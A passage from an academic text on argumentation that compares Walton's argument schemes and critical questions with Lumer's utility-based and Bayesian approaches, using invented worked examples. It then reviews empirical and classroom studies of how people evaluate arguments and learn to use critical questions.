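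Lumer has no particular objection to Walton's scheme when an action conflicts with no other goal and has no other important consequences. But most actions have such conflicts or consequences, and the scheme gives no guidance in those cases. A critic who asks all five questions learns that the ban would reduce access, but not whether to give up the ban. The scheme doesn't account for how important or probable each consequence is, so someone can use it to recommend an action without comparing its expected value with that of the alternatives.

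The question about efficiency doesn't solve this. Costs are consequences, so the question about side effects already covers them, and the cheapest way to reach a goal may be worse overall than a more expensive one with other benefits. Lumer also objects, as with Walton's other schemes, that nobody has justified the step from the premises to the conclusion, and that neither logic nor probability theory supports it here.

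A defender could reply that the conclusion is only presumptive, meaning that the councillor's reason for a ban holds until somebody objects. That fairly describes the start of the discussion, but the resident has now objected, and the two of them need a way to weigh his objections against her reason.

Lumer replaces the scheme with two. The first works out how desirable an action is. It lists all the relevant consequences and gives each a probability, p, and a desirability, u, which is negative for bad consequences. If the action has a desirability of its own, u₀, then:

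desirability of the action = u₀ + p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In the second scheme, the arguer compares all the relevant options and concludes that the one with the highest total is best. The table shows this comparison for the car ban, again with invented figures. Each entry is a desirability multiplied by a probability. Doing nothing counts as 0, and so does the desirability of each action in itself.

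| Consequence | Ban without exemption | Ban with exemption | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air in the centre | 60 × 0.9 = 54 | 60 × 0.9 = 54 | 40 × 0.8 = 32 |
| Dirtier air on the ring road | −30 × 0.7 = −21 | −30 × 0.7 = −21 | −15 × 0.6 = −9 |
| Harder or dearer access by car | −20 × 1 = −20 | −10 × 1 = −10 | −10 × 1 = −10 |
| Quieter streets | 15 × 0.8 = 12 | 15 × 0.8 = 12 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
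| Money for buses | 0 | 0 | 20 × 0.7 = 14 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** | **31** |

The ban with an exemption is better than the charge, and the charge is better than the councillor's original ban. The original ban is still better than doing nothing, and it does more than the charge for the air in the centre. Walton's scheme would have supported the original ban on that ground alone.

### How far the questions already meet the objection

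The best option is in the table only because the resident asked about side effects. Lumer's second scheme requires a list of all the relevant options, and his first a list of all the relevant consequences, but neither includes a method for finding them. The critical questions help with that. Lumer would turn the answers to four of Walton's five questions into premises. He thinks the remaining question, about feasibility, belongs in a separate argument supporting the minor premise.

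Walton's older, five-premise version comes closer to what Lumer wants than the 2008 version. Someone who uses it can claim to have selected the most acceptable action, and has to claim that the goal is worth the action. But it includes no method for establishing either claim. Lumer makes a similar criticism of a flow chart in Walton's 1990 book, which has the user select the best action but gives no method for doing so. He also finds it surprising that the 2008 compendium has 21 schemes for practical arguments but none that combines them. Atkinson and colleagues, who build on Walton's work, likewise find it hard to see from the compendium how these schemes are related.

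In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already adopted much of what Lumer asks for. They give the most important value a weight of 1 and the others smaller weights, then calculate the expected utility of each action. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they betray each other. If a player values the other's money half as much as his own, cooperating is the better choice when the chance that the other will cooperate is below about two-thirds.

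This approach has its own critical questions. The critic asks whether anyone has left out a relevant value, included an irrelevant one, or given a value too much or too little weight. If an argument holds only within some range of probabilities, she also asks whether the true probability is likely to be in that range. For example, with the other figures unchanged, the car ban with an exemption is better than the charge as long as the chance of dirtier air on the ring road is below about 83 per cent. The councillor therefore only has to show that the chance isn't much higher than her estimate of 70 per cent.

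The critical questions can therefore answer most of Lumer's objection once they include weights and probabilities, though by then the scheme resembles his own. Someone still has to supply the numbers, and Atkinson and colleagues quote Searle's view that people's preferences are typically the product of practical reasoning and so can't simply be its starting point. The councillor probably had no figure for disabled people's access until she read the letters. Lumer doesn't expect people to calculate in everyday life. Somebody at a party can say that it's best to go home because everyone is tired and nothing much is going to happen. But he holds that such an argument is good only if its full version is also good.

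Lumer's replacement is also limited for a city's purposes because it concludes that an action is best for one particular person, while the ban would give some people cleaner air in the centre and others dirtier air along the ring road. Adding 54 and −21 assumes that a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another. Lumer says that weighing different people's interests is a matter for ethics and criticises Walton's practical schemes for leaving it out, but his own two schemes do too. A parent at the school on the ring road could accept every figure in the table and still object to the ban.

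## How much each answer should count: probabilities and people's judgements

Suppose Dr Rao is a good toxicologist but tested only three taps and once did paid work for the water company. The small sample and the paid work each weaken the argument a little, but they don't clearly defeat it. The householder still has to decide how confident to be that the water is safe. She can use Walton's questions to find out what matters, but they don't give her a way to work out how much each answer should count.

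Some psychologists think probability theory can show how much each answer should count. In 2006, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued that a theory of argument should explain what makes one argument stronger than another, and that it should be Bayesian. Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of belief and use Bayes' theorem to revise it when evidence arrives.

### Belief after an expert's word

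Before she hears from Dr Rao, the householder thinks the water is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so P(safe) = 0.5. She estimates that the probability of Dr Rao calling the water safe is 0.9 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe. Bayes' rule gives her new degree of belief. The vertical bar means "given that", and "says safe" stands for Dr Rao's statement.

P(safe | says safe) = P(says safe | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(says safe | safe) × P(safe) + P(says safe | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

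= 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

If doubts about Dr Rao's honesty raise the second estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the result is only 0.60, because the likelihood ratio (the first estimate divided by the second) falls from 4.5 to 1.5. At a ratio of 1, Dr Rao would be equally likely to say "safe" whether or not the water was safe, so her statement would provide no evidence.

Her starting point matters as well:

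| Belief that the water is safe, before Dr Rao speaks | Afterwards, if Dr Rao seems honest (0.2) | Afterwards, if she doubts Dr Rao's honesty (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Someone who has good reason to think the water is dangerous should still think so after hearing Dr Rao, even if every question about Dr Rao has a good answer. The same doubt about Dr Rao's honesty also reduces confidence that the water is safe far less for a householder who was already confident than for one who was undecided.

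Raising the 0.2 to 0.6 requires serious doubt about Dr Rao's honesty. Suppose a dishonest Dr Rao would call the water safe nine times out of ten, whatever its condition. Then 0.6 implies a 57 per cent chance that Dr Rao is dishonest. If the householder put that chance at 10 per cent, the 0.2 would rise only to 0.27, and her belief would be 0.77 instead of 0.82. The Carneades model of 2007 can't represent this difference in degree, because in it an allegation of bias either fails and changes nothing or succeeds and removes the argument.

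### The six questions in the model

*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) turns Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain matters affect the probability of others. The expert's report depends on whether the claim is true and on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. Such a network can also include other experts' reports and the evidence that an expert relies on.

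The table shows how a bad answer to each of Walton's questions might change the estimates. It starts from a belief of 0.50, and all the figures are invented.

| What the householder learns | Chance of this evidence if the water is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Her belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong with the argument. | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Expertise and field: the danger is bacteria, and Dr Rao can only guess. | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
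| Opinion: Dr Rao said only that there was no lead above the legal limit. | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Trustworthiness: Dr Rao may be protecting the water company. | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Consistency: the county laboratory says that the water is unsafe. | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Backup evidence: Dr Rao ran no tests and relied on general knowledge. | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The consistency row combines two reports. If the laboratory is as accurate as Dr Rao, the probability that it reports the water as unsafe is 0.1 when the water is safe and 0.8 when it is unsafe. The householder multiplies these by Dr Rao's 0.9 and 0.2 respectively.

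This row is the only one in which her belief falls below 0.50. In Bayesian terms, an undercutter moves the likelihood ratio of Dr Rao's statement towards 1, so her belief moves back towards its starting value. A rebuttal is new evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1, which can push her belief below that value.

In the model, good answers also strengthen the argument. If the laboratory agrees with Dr Rao, the householder's belief rises from 0.82 to about 0.95. In Carneades, by contrast, agreement between experts only means that nobody has established an exception. The rise to 0.95 assumes the laboratory reached its verdict independently. If its staff simply read Dr Rao's report and endorsed it, their agreement adds little or nothing.

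Something similar applies to backup evidence. If the householder can read the test results and understands them as well as Dr Rao does, Dr Rao's opinion of them should no longer affect what the householder believes.

### Walton's own rule for strength

Walton proposed a way to measure an argument's strength in 1992 and used it again in a 2008 book on witness testimony. The method distinguishes linked arguments, whose premises support the conclusion only in combination, from convergent ones, whose premises each support it separately. A linked argument is as plausible as its least plausible premise. In a convergent argument, the conclusion is at least as plausible as the strongest premise.

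Bayesian critics object to both parts of the rule. Suppose an argument's two premises are that a coin will land heads on the first toss and that it will land heads on the second, and its conclusion is that both will happen. Each premise has a probability of 0.5, but the conclusion has a probability of 0.25. Walton discussed this example and conceded that plausibility seems to behave like probability here.

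Walton illustrates convergent arguments with two sincere witnesses to a fire at a university, Virgil and the somewhat less reliable Vanessa. Under his rule, the fire is at least as plausible as Virgil's testimony alone makes it. The rule doesn't specify whether Vanessa's testimony makes the fire more plausible, or by how much. On the Bayesian account, each independent witness raises the probability of a fire by an amount that depends on that witness's reliability.

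The rule for linked arguments also conflicts with how people judge. In *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), Hahn, Harris and Corner had people rate short dialogues in which Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe. Dave has read that either one experiment or fifty found no side effects, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Walton treats what a source says and the source's reliability as linked, so on his rule only the weaker of the two should count. If the email is less plausible than either report, the number of experiments it describes should make no difference.

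People's ratings depended on both the source and the number of experiments. The number of experiments mattered more when the source was *Science*, as the Bayesian model predicts, because an unreliable source limits how much even an excellent report can support a conclusion. This is good evidence against judging an argument's strength by its weakest premise, but not against Walton's schemes and questions.

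### When nobody knows the probabilities

A defender of Walton can reply that the householder does not know whether Dr Rao would call unsafe water safe two times in ten or four times in ten. Walton developed presumptive reasoning for people without such figures, and he generally thought of probabilities as statistics. The householder can ask whether Dr Rao tested the water, learn that there were no tests, and sensibly stop relying on Dr Rao without estimating any probabilities.

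Bayesians answer that the probabilities measure the householder's own uncertainty, so they need not be statistics. She can also use a range. If she thinks the 0.2 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, her belief ends up between 0.90 and 0.69. Whether she needs to narrow the range depends on what is at stake.

The reply is right that the questions come first, because nobody can estimate the effect of a conflict of interest that nobody has thought of, and Bayes' rule can't be used to find one. Bayesians accept this, and treat Walton's questions as a good guide to what a network should include. But the householder still has to weigh her mixed answers, and even without numbers she relies on rough ideas of how often experts with old ties to a company mislead people. If she writes her estimates down, other people can dispute them.

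Estimates can also come from research. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account* (2022) uses studies of what makes experts reliable to rework Walton's questions about expert opinion, then puts the new questions into a Bayesian network. Such a network can express Mizrahi's objection to relying on experts, because when experts in a field do little better than chance, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

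Harris and colleagues tested their network in two experiments. Participants rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had supported it, and Harris and colleagues found the ratings "broadly consistent" with the model's numerical predictions. This suggests that people's judgements move in roughly the right direction and by roughly the right amount, but not that people calculate probabilities. They could produce similar ratings by following a rough rule that a claim deserves belief only if its source is both competent and honest.

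### What untrained people look for

Theorists wrote the lists of critical questions, and other people may judge arguments by different standards. The pragma-dialectical school wants its rules to be acceptable to ordinary speakers. In more than twenty experiments, published together in 2009, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels found that people almost always judged fallacious moves less reasonable than sound ones. But when the researchers asked participants aged 15 to 17 to write down their reasons, a great many gave none, so people might have reached the right verdicts without using the theory's criteria.

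Garssen found in 1997 that secondary school pupils seldom used such criteria in written comments. Only 32 per cent of their comments on analogies raised a point specific to analogies. The figure was 11 per cent for causal arguments and 6 per cent for symptomatic arguments.

In *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) interviewed 24 students at a Dutch university and 84 visitors to a public library, none with any training in argumentation. Each participant imagined applying for a job as a minister's speechwriter and worked with a single type of argument. They first invented one strong and one weak argument for a claim, then ranked five to seven ready-made arguments. After each task an interviewer asked for their reasons, and the researchers later inferred the criterion behind each remark. A second rater labelled 115 of the remarks and agreed well with the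 first.

One ready-made argument was that three famous footballers considered nuclear energy the best way to produce power. A participant ranked it low because the players were known for football, not for expertise in nuclear energy. The participant was in effect asking Walton's question about the expert's field.

The table shows how many people used each criterion.

| Type of argument | Criteria that more than half used | Criteria that fewer used |
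|---|---|---|
| Authority (24 people) | Expertise 24, trustworthiness 22, careful wording 16, how recent the opinion is 13 | Consistency with the source's earlier statements 5, agreement with other sources 2 |
| Analogy (21) | Relevant similarities 20, differences 19, overall similarity 18, truth of the claim about the compared case 17, relevance 12 | General acceptability 8 |
| Example (20) | Relevance of the example 17, whether it shows a causal link 17 | Number of examples 9, truth of the example 9, concreteness 7, typicality 3 |
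| Cause to effect (20) | Whether the cause is sufficient 19 | Relevance 7, whether the cause is both sufficient and necessary 6, whether it is necessary 4 |
| Good consequences (22) | Desirability of the effect 22, seriousness of the problem 22, effectiveness 20 | Efficiency 7, relevance 7, costs and disadvantages 6, general acceptability 5 |

Most people thus used several of the criteria behind the critical questions without having seen a list of them. They also used two criteria missing from Walton's six questions about experts. Thirteen asked whether an opinion was out of date, for instance about a remark the physicist Robert Oppenheimer made in the early 1950s. Some trusted an expert more for saying that nuclear energy could help "under certain circumstances" than for making a claim without qualification.

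Hardly anyone asked whether other experts agreed, although this question had the largest effect on belief in the water example. Only six of the 22 people who judged arguments from consequences mentioned costs or disadvantages, the consideration that led the councillor to exempt disabled drivers from the car ban. People may have these criteria without mentioning them, because participants had to rank arguments, and once they had one good reason for a ranking they didn't need another. They were also told to judge the arguments and not the policies, so some may have thought that costs were irrelevant.

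The count for expertise is harder to interpret, because it combines being an expert, having expertise in the right field and being able to provide evidence. It doesn't show how many of the 24 students would have asked whether Dr Rao had tested the water. The ranking task also made the faults easy to see, because students could compare the footballers with a professor of nuclear physics, whereas the neighbour's argument is presented without a better one for comparison.

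### Noticing a fault and being less convinced by it

Researchers can give different people sound and faulty versions of the same argument and see whether the faulty version convinces them less. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, had 235 untrained people rate how far they accepted 30 claims that something was desirable. An argument from analogy, authority or consequences supported each claim, and some arguments violated a criterion for their type. Schellens, Hoeken and Šorm (2014), in *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences*, tested nine criteria on 196 people, using 30 claims about what was likely to happen.

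Most of the faults made people less willing to accept the claim. For appeals to authority, an untrustworthy source lowered acceptance in both experiments, and an out-of-date opinion lowered it in the 2012 experiment. Poor analogies, undesirable effects, irrelevant examples and insufficient causes lowered it too. But lack of expertise did not always lower acceptance as predicted, even though every student in the interviews used expertise as a criterion. Whether an action would work also affected acceptance less consistently than expected. Schellens and colleagues suggest that the faulty versions may have been too subtle.

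Later results make that explanation less convincing. In one experiment, 237 Americans and 231 Britons each read ten claims, such as that computer games improve people's sense of direction. Eight came with support, either figures from a study or a professor's word. Half the professors worked in a relevant field, such as game research, and the others in an irrelevant one, such as linguistics. When asked directly, both groups rated the relevant professors as clearly more expert. On a five-point scale, the Americans gave them 3.68 and the others 2.78, while the British gave 3.82 and 2.54.

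The quality of the evidence had much less effect on what people believed. Across both countries and both kinds of evidence, good evidence raised acceptance of a claim by 0.32 points out of five and poor evidence by 0.15. In Britain, the professor's field had a small but statistically significant effect, and the quality of the figures had a larger one. Among the Americans, neither effect was significant.

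Some of this may be reasonable. A linguist at a good university may know more than most people about how to read research on games, so the likelihood ratio for the linguist's word could be slightly above 1. Still, the participants rated the two kinds of professor far apart only when somebody asked about their expertise, and nobody asked while they were judging the claims. If people don't think of the field question at the right moment, a list could help even those who already accept that the expert's field matters.

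The American result is unusual in this research. A meta-analysis of 26 comparisons, drawn from that experiment and earlier ones in the Netherlands, France, Germany, India and Turkey, found that people accept claims more readily when the supporting arguments meet criteria of this kind. The effect is well established, but the average correlation was about 0.20, which leaves most of the variation in people's judgements unexplained.

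### Influences that the questions leave out

*Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (2026) reports some other factors that affect trust. People first named the attributes they considered relevant in an expert. In a second study, 498 others read short biographies of invented experts that varied on several of these attributes, including whether the expert had a relevant degree, had studied the topic for long and had won recognition from other researchers. The overall conclusion was that politics mattered more than credentials.

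Bayes' rule can justify some distrust of an expert who says something you think unlikely. Suppose a householder thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the water is safe, and a 10 per cent chance that Dr Rao is a dishonest expert who usually calls water safe whatever its condition. If Dr Rao says the water is safe, the householder should raise her estimate of Dr Rao's dishonesty to 27 per cent. If she had begun undecided about the water, she should raise it only to 15 per cent. In 2011 Jarvstad and Hahn found that people do judge a source's reliability from what the source says, even when they can't check it. So two people with different beliefs can reasonably come to trust the same expert to different degrees. But this doesn't justify distrusting a toxicologist's water tests because of how the toxicologist votes, unless politics could plausibly have affected the tests.

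An expert's manner also affects how persuasive they are, though it is even less relevant. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (2021), 456 people eligible for jury service judged evidence from a clinical psychologist who predicted that a defendant would commit a violent offence. They also rated the psychologist on eight points similar to Walton's six questions, including field, opinion, support, consistency and trustworthiness. Dislikeable experts were less persuasive. A list of questions may not prevent this, because a juror who dislikes an expert can easily answer the one about trustworthiness more harshly.

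## Classroom experiments on teaching critical questions

People who judge an expert's claim without thinking to ask about the expert's field might learn to ask if taught critical questions. Writers could use the questions too. Rapanta (2022), in *Douglas Walton's Contributions in Education*, describes a 2009 study by Ferretti, Lewis and Andrews-Weckerly of essays on whether pupils should get more homework. The middle-grade pupils who wrote them relied overwhelmingly on the argument from consequences, which suits a policy question. But they mostly didn't address that scheme's critical questions, and their essays were not very persuasive.

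Researchers have since taught schemes or critical questions to schoolchildren, undergraduates and doctoral students. They have measured whether writers address more objections, write better essays, learn more about the subject, and carry the habit over to new topics. *Argumentative Reasoning* (2025), a review of how people develop and train this ability, counts anticipating and defending against challenges among the skills of proficient arguers, so it makes sense to look for objections in essays. But a pupil can address an objection without making the essay much better, for example by adding "Some people say homework is boring, but so is work."

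### Schemes with and without their questions

*Teaching critical questions about argumentation through the revising process* (Song and Ferretti, 2013) compared three matched groups of undergraduates, 30 people in all. The teaching took seven lessons and followed self-regulated strategy development, in which the teacher explains and demonstrates a writing strategy, helps students practise it, and gradually withdraws the help until they can use it alone. The strategy in this study was a way of revising an argumentative essay.

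The table shows what each group learned, with invented examples of how a student might revise an essay on homework.

| Group | What the students learned | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes with questions | To revise by asking and answering critical questions about arguments from consequences and from example | "More homework will raise grades. It could also cost pupils sleep, but half an hour a day is too little to do that." |
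| Schemes alone | To revise by using schemes to support their standpoint | "More homework will raise grades. At my old school, grades rose when teachers began to set more." |
| No instruction | Nothing about schemes or questions | Whatever the student would normally change |

Song and Ferretti tested the students after the lessons and again two weeks later. The students who had learned the questions wrote better essays than those in the other two groups. Their essays also contained more counterarguments, more alternative standpoints and more replies to objections. (Education researchers usually call such replies rebuttals, which is not Pollock's sense of the word.)

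The comparison between the two groups that had lessons is more informative. Students with no instruction also had no practice in revising, so doing better than them is little evidence about critical questions in particular. Students who learned only the schemes did practise revising, but they wrote weaker essays than those who also learned the questions. Apparently, knowing how to build a type of argument doesn't make a writer look for its weaknesses. This fits the 2009 homework essays, in which students readily used the argument from consequences but seldom tested it.

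In a study of history essays summarised by Rapanta, De La Paz and colleagues (2012) found that good writers relied particularly on the schemes for argument from example, consequences and expert opinion. Song and Ferretti's result suggests that weaker writers need to learn the critical questions as well as these schemes.

However, the lessons differed in more than the questions. One group learned to look for weaknesses in its own arguments, while the other learned to support its standpoint. The second group might have written equally good essays if a teacher had simply told it to think of objections and answer them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of Walton's questions from the effect of asking students to consider the other side.

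The groups were also very small, with ten people in each. At that size, a simple comparison of two groups is statistically significant only if their averages differ by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. If the questions really improved essays by 0.5 standard deviations, which would be a useful gain, such a comparison would detect it less than one time in five. Matching the groups improves the odds, but significant results from so few people still tend to exaggerate an effect, because only large differences reach significance.

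Some of the measures also favoured the first group, because students who practise answering critical questions will write more counterarguments and replies. The rating of overall quality is better evidence that they wrote better essays, though it is weaker if the raters gave credit for dealing with objections. Song and Ferretti looked beyond the immediate effect by testing students two weeks later, but that is too soon to show a lasting habit.

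### When everyone has to answer the other side

One way to test whether critical questions add anything to ordinary advice about objections is to give all students the advice and only some of them the questions. Wissinger (2012), in *Using Argumentative Discussions to Enhance the Written Arguments of Middle School Students*, came close to this with 151 sixth- and seventh-graders at a public school in Pennsylvania.

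Wissinger randomly assigned the pupils within each of six classes to one of two conditions, and then to small groups of six to eight. Twelve groups learned schemes and critical questions, and the other 12 did not. Nine teachers, including Wissinger, led the groups. The teachers switched conditions for the second topic and switched back for the third, which limited the effect of any one teacher's skill.

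Over three weeks, the pupils studied three controversies: the removal of the Cherokee from Georgia, the Mexican–American War, and the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, which drew the United States further into the Vietnam War. For each topic, they read historical documents, held two 40-minute discussions and wrote an essay.

The 12 experimental groups learned two schemes, expert opinion and consequences. In the first week they read President Andrew Jackson's message to Congress in favour of removing the Cherokee, and statements by missionaries who opposed the removal. Nearly all the pupils agreed with the missionaries. Even so, after asking whether the missionaries were a trustworthy source, most groups could list three or four points against them. Some seventh-graders noted that the missionaries were friends of the Cherokee and might have exaggerated their achievements. Others pointed out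 that the missionaries would also have to move to barren land if the Cherokee had to leave.

The 12 comparison groups discussed the same documents using questions based on the school's reading textbook. The questions were about the main characters, the author's purpose and position, and the main idea.

Pupils in both conditions also learned a memory aid for essays called DARE: develop a stance, add evidence, rebut the other side's arguments, and end by restating the stance. Wissinger included it because earlier research had found that discussions and lessons on argument often failed to improve children's writing.

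After the three weeks, the pupils who had learned critical questions scored higher on a measure of historical thinking. Raters looked for four things in each essay:

- evidence and explanation in support of claims
- treatment of the documents as their authors' points of view and not as the plain truth
- attention to the time and place of events
- replies to the other side's arguments

The advice to answer the other side can't explain this result, because both conditions received it. In this respect, the study is stronger evidence for critical questions than Song and Ferretti's. But the comparison groups spent their discussions on characters and main ideas, which gave them less reason to look for weaknesses. They might have done as well if they had spent those 40 minutes on the question "What would the other side say to this?"

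The educational psychologist Michael Nussbaum, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has students raise objections from the start, using a V-shaped worksheet called an argumentation vee diagram. Students write arguments on one side and counterarguments on the other, then write a concluding paragraph at the bottom that takes both into account.

Nussbaum and Edwards (2011) combined the diagram with critical questions in seventh-grade social studies classes. Thirty pupils in three class sections took part, and one section served as the comparison group. The pupils helped choose the questions for the worksheet and could add their own during discussions, such as "Who will pay for it?"

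*Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions* reproduces part of a discussion on whether to raise petrol taxes to slow global warming. One pupil thought this unnecessary because manufacturers could make cars that run on water. Nussbaum, who led the discussion, asked whether such cars were practical and what one would cost, and the pupils began to argue about the price. The questions clearly advanced the discussion, but at that point an expert was asking them, and the pupils might not have thought of them on their own.

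Over time, the pupils who used the questions made more arguments that took both sides into account. According to Rapanta, they weighed the sides against each other, refuted one, or combined the two. Others appeared to consider both sides but only restated or expanded on the one they already thought stronger.

Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues (2018), in *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments*, studied three sections of an undergraduate seminar. Before and during discussions of social issues such as drug legalisation, all the students filled in vee diagrams, which required counterarguments and a conclusion that took account of them. In two sections, the diagram also included a box of critical questions for the argument from consequences. Over time, the students in those sections wrote more refutations related to the critical questions than the students in the third.

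Of these studies, the seminar comes closest to showing that critical questions add something beyond asking students for both sides of an issue. But the result is narrow, because it concerns the kind of refutation the box suggested. Nussbaum and colleagues also compared whole sections instead of assigning individual students at random, and only one section had the plain diagram. The difference developed over time, so it probably wasn't just a difference in initial ability. But the section with the plain diagram might, for example, have had quieter discussions all term, which would have left its students with fewer refutations to write down.

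### Better essays and more knowledge

Writers can address more objections without producing better essays. Song and Ferretti found an improvement in overall quality, but Wissinger, using the scoring guide from Pennsylvania's state tests, found no significant difference between conditions. Essays in both conditions generally scored as proficient or advanced, which left limited room for improvement and may have hidden a small effect.

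The students also used the questions differently. Song and Ferretti's undergraduates applied them to their own drafts, while Wissinger's pupils applied them to historical documents before writing their essays. Perhaps the questions improve an essay most when the writer uses them to revise it. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, including the students' ages and the length of the teaching.

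Wissinger found no difference in the length of the essays either. Longer essays give pupils more chances to mention evidence or answer an objection, but this is unlikely to explain the higher scores for historical thinking. The scoring was fairly reliable, with a correlation between the two raters' scores of at least 0.95 for three of the four parts and 0.83 for replies to the other side.

Pupils who had learned the critical questions also did better at the end on a multiple-choice history test, which covered 12 facts and concepts from the three controversies and a fourth topic, America in the 1950s. Most of the other measures in these studies test the reasoning that the researchers taught, but a pupil can't answer a question about the Mexican–American War just by knowing how to raise objections. This result is therefore some of the better evidence that the questions helped the pupils.

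Wissinger expected the gain partly because the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had suggested that students who notice inconsistencies in one another's thinking become curious and want to fill the gaps in their knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that students who ask whether Jackson was a reliable source have to recall what they know about him, and so rehearse the facts.

He also expected that pupils who asked critical questions in discussions would start to ask them automatically when reading alone, and so understand texts better. A ten-question reading test showed no significant difference between these pupils and the comparison groups. This may be because the comparison groups had practised with questions designed for reading comprehension, such as those about an author's main idea and purpose.

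Rapanta and Macagno (2019), in *Evaluation and Promotion of Argumentative Reasoning Among University Students*, assessed writing by counting good and bad arguments. Seven first-year doctoral students at a public university in Lisbon took a voluntary academic writing course of eleven two-hour sessions over about three months. Six sessions covered the arguments a research paper needs, such as those that show why its problem matters, and the schemes that fit each part. The others covered topics such as citation and literature reviews.

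Rapanta and Macagno compared a text each student submitted at the start with another from the end. They counted the schemes and paraschemes in each. Paraschemes are Walton's term for shortcut versions of schemes that jump to the conclusion, such as "An expert says so, so it's true." A proper argument from expert opinion would have to take account of the critical questions.

The students came to use more schemes and fewer paraschemes. By the end, six of the seven used no paraschemes in the main parts of their argument. The seventh was turning a master's dissertation into a paper and, Rapanta and Macagno suggest, had concentrated on its layout. The changes were large. On average, schemes rose by about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the students' individual changes, and paraschemes fell by about 1.0 times.

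These figures are weak evidence about the effect of critical questions. There was no control group, and doctoral students are likely to improve a draft in three months anyway. The instructors also guided the students' work on their drafts, so the final versions partly reflect what the instructors noticed. And the course combined schemes with diagrams based on Toulmin's model, advice on sources and practice in writing paragraphs. Rapanta and Macagno call their research an exploratory case study and recommend proper experiments.

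The published p-values, about 0.003 for the rise in schemes and 0.019 for the fall in paraschemes, come from one-sided tests, which can detect a change in only one direction. Two-sided tests would double both values but leave them below 0.05. The small sample and the lack of a control group are much bigger problems.

### Carrying the questions to new topics

Students gain little if they can question arguments only on the topics covered in their lessons. Wissinger cites earlier work that gave some reason for pessimism. Reznitskaya and her colleagues gave children two lessons on argument and held four discussions with them, but many of the children still couldn't use what they had learned to write better arguments.

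Wissinger's own test required some transfer. Before and after the three weeks, pupils wrote about whether the happy image of America in the 1950s was a myth, a topic the lessons did not cover. He had also withdrawn the worksheets and reminders by the third controversy, so pupils had to remember the method. They still did better on historical thinking than the comparison groups. But the new task closely resembled the old ones, since pupils again read two sources about a disputed piece of history and wrote an essay.

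In Nussbaum and colleagues' undergraduate seminar, students who had used the box of questions also wrote more refutations than the other students in an in-class essay without prompts, but not in a longer course paper on whistleblowing. They did explicitly mention moral principles more often in that paper.

Nussbaum and colleagues suggest that the students were developing a habit of weighing arguments, which gradually became automatic. That would explain the result of the in-class essay. The failure in the course paper may be partly due to its topic. The box contained questions about consequences, but an argument about whistleblowing can also depend on loyalty, promises or a duty to the public. Students who had learned one scheme's questions had none for those arguments. Alternatively, students with weeks to write a paper may look for objections even without being taught to, which would leave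 little difference between the sections.

If the choice of topic is the explanation, teachers need to cover more schemes or teach questions that don't depend on schemes. Nussbaum and his co-authors chose the second option. *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions* explains that there are too many schemes to teach, and that many real arguments fit a scheme badly or fit more than one. They replaced the separate lists with nine groups of questions for any argument, in part because of Yu and Zenker's work on a general procedure. Pupils ask:

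1. Is there an argument here, and what is its conclusion?
2. What do its terms mean?
3. How good is the evidence?
4. Are any of the reasons or assumptions false?
5. Are there missing steps?
6. Do other explanations or conclusions fit the evidence?
7. What is missing or weak?
8. Does a gain in one respect mean a loss in another?
9. Given all these answers, is it rational to accept the conclusion?

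Pupils have to start with the first question and end with the last, but they can ask the others in any order. Many pupils believe that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the moon, and cite eclipses as evidence. A classmate could ask how a round Earth casts a shadow with a straight edge, as it would have to at half moon. This question points to a missing step, which pupils can notice without identifying the scheme.

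### The questions in science lessons

Studies of this general list have focused as much on teachers as on pupils. Nussbaum, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Critical Questions Model of Argumentation for Science Teacher Professional Learning*, trained seven secondary-school science teachers for a year. Each teacher designed and taught three lessons based on argument. The pupils became better at criticising premises, especially analogies. Results were mixed for criticising evidence and considering alternative explanations.

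Those two skills matter a great deal in science. Noticing a poor analogy between an atom and the solar system is useful, but a pupil can still accept a bad explanation if they never ask whether another cause could produce the same data. The teachers found some questions more useful than others. Nussbaum and colleagues concluded that learning to teach argument takes a long time.

Van Winkle, Putney and Nussbaum (2020), in *Teachers' Use of Critical Questions for Argument Evaluation*, found that science teachers adopted critical questions to different degrees after a year of coaching. Pupils whose teachers used the questions more asked more critical questions themselves and wrote better. However, the teachers chose how much to use the questions. Confident teachers with cooperative classes may have used them most, and their pupils might also have improved with another method. Teachers also struggled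 to fit the questions into a crowded curriculum and to adapt them for pupils who were still learning English.

For *Extending Science Instruction beyond the CER* (2024), Nussbaum, Van Winkle and colleagues worked with six middle-school science teachers. CER (claim, evidence and reasoning) is a common format in school science, derived from Toulmin's model. It helps pupils build an argument but puts little emphasis on criticising one, so the teachers added critical questions.

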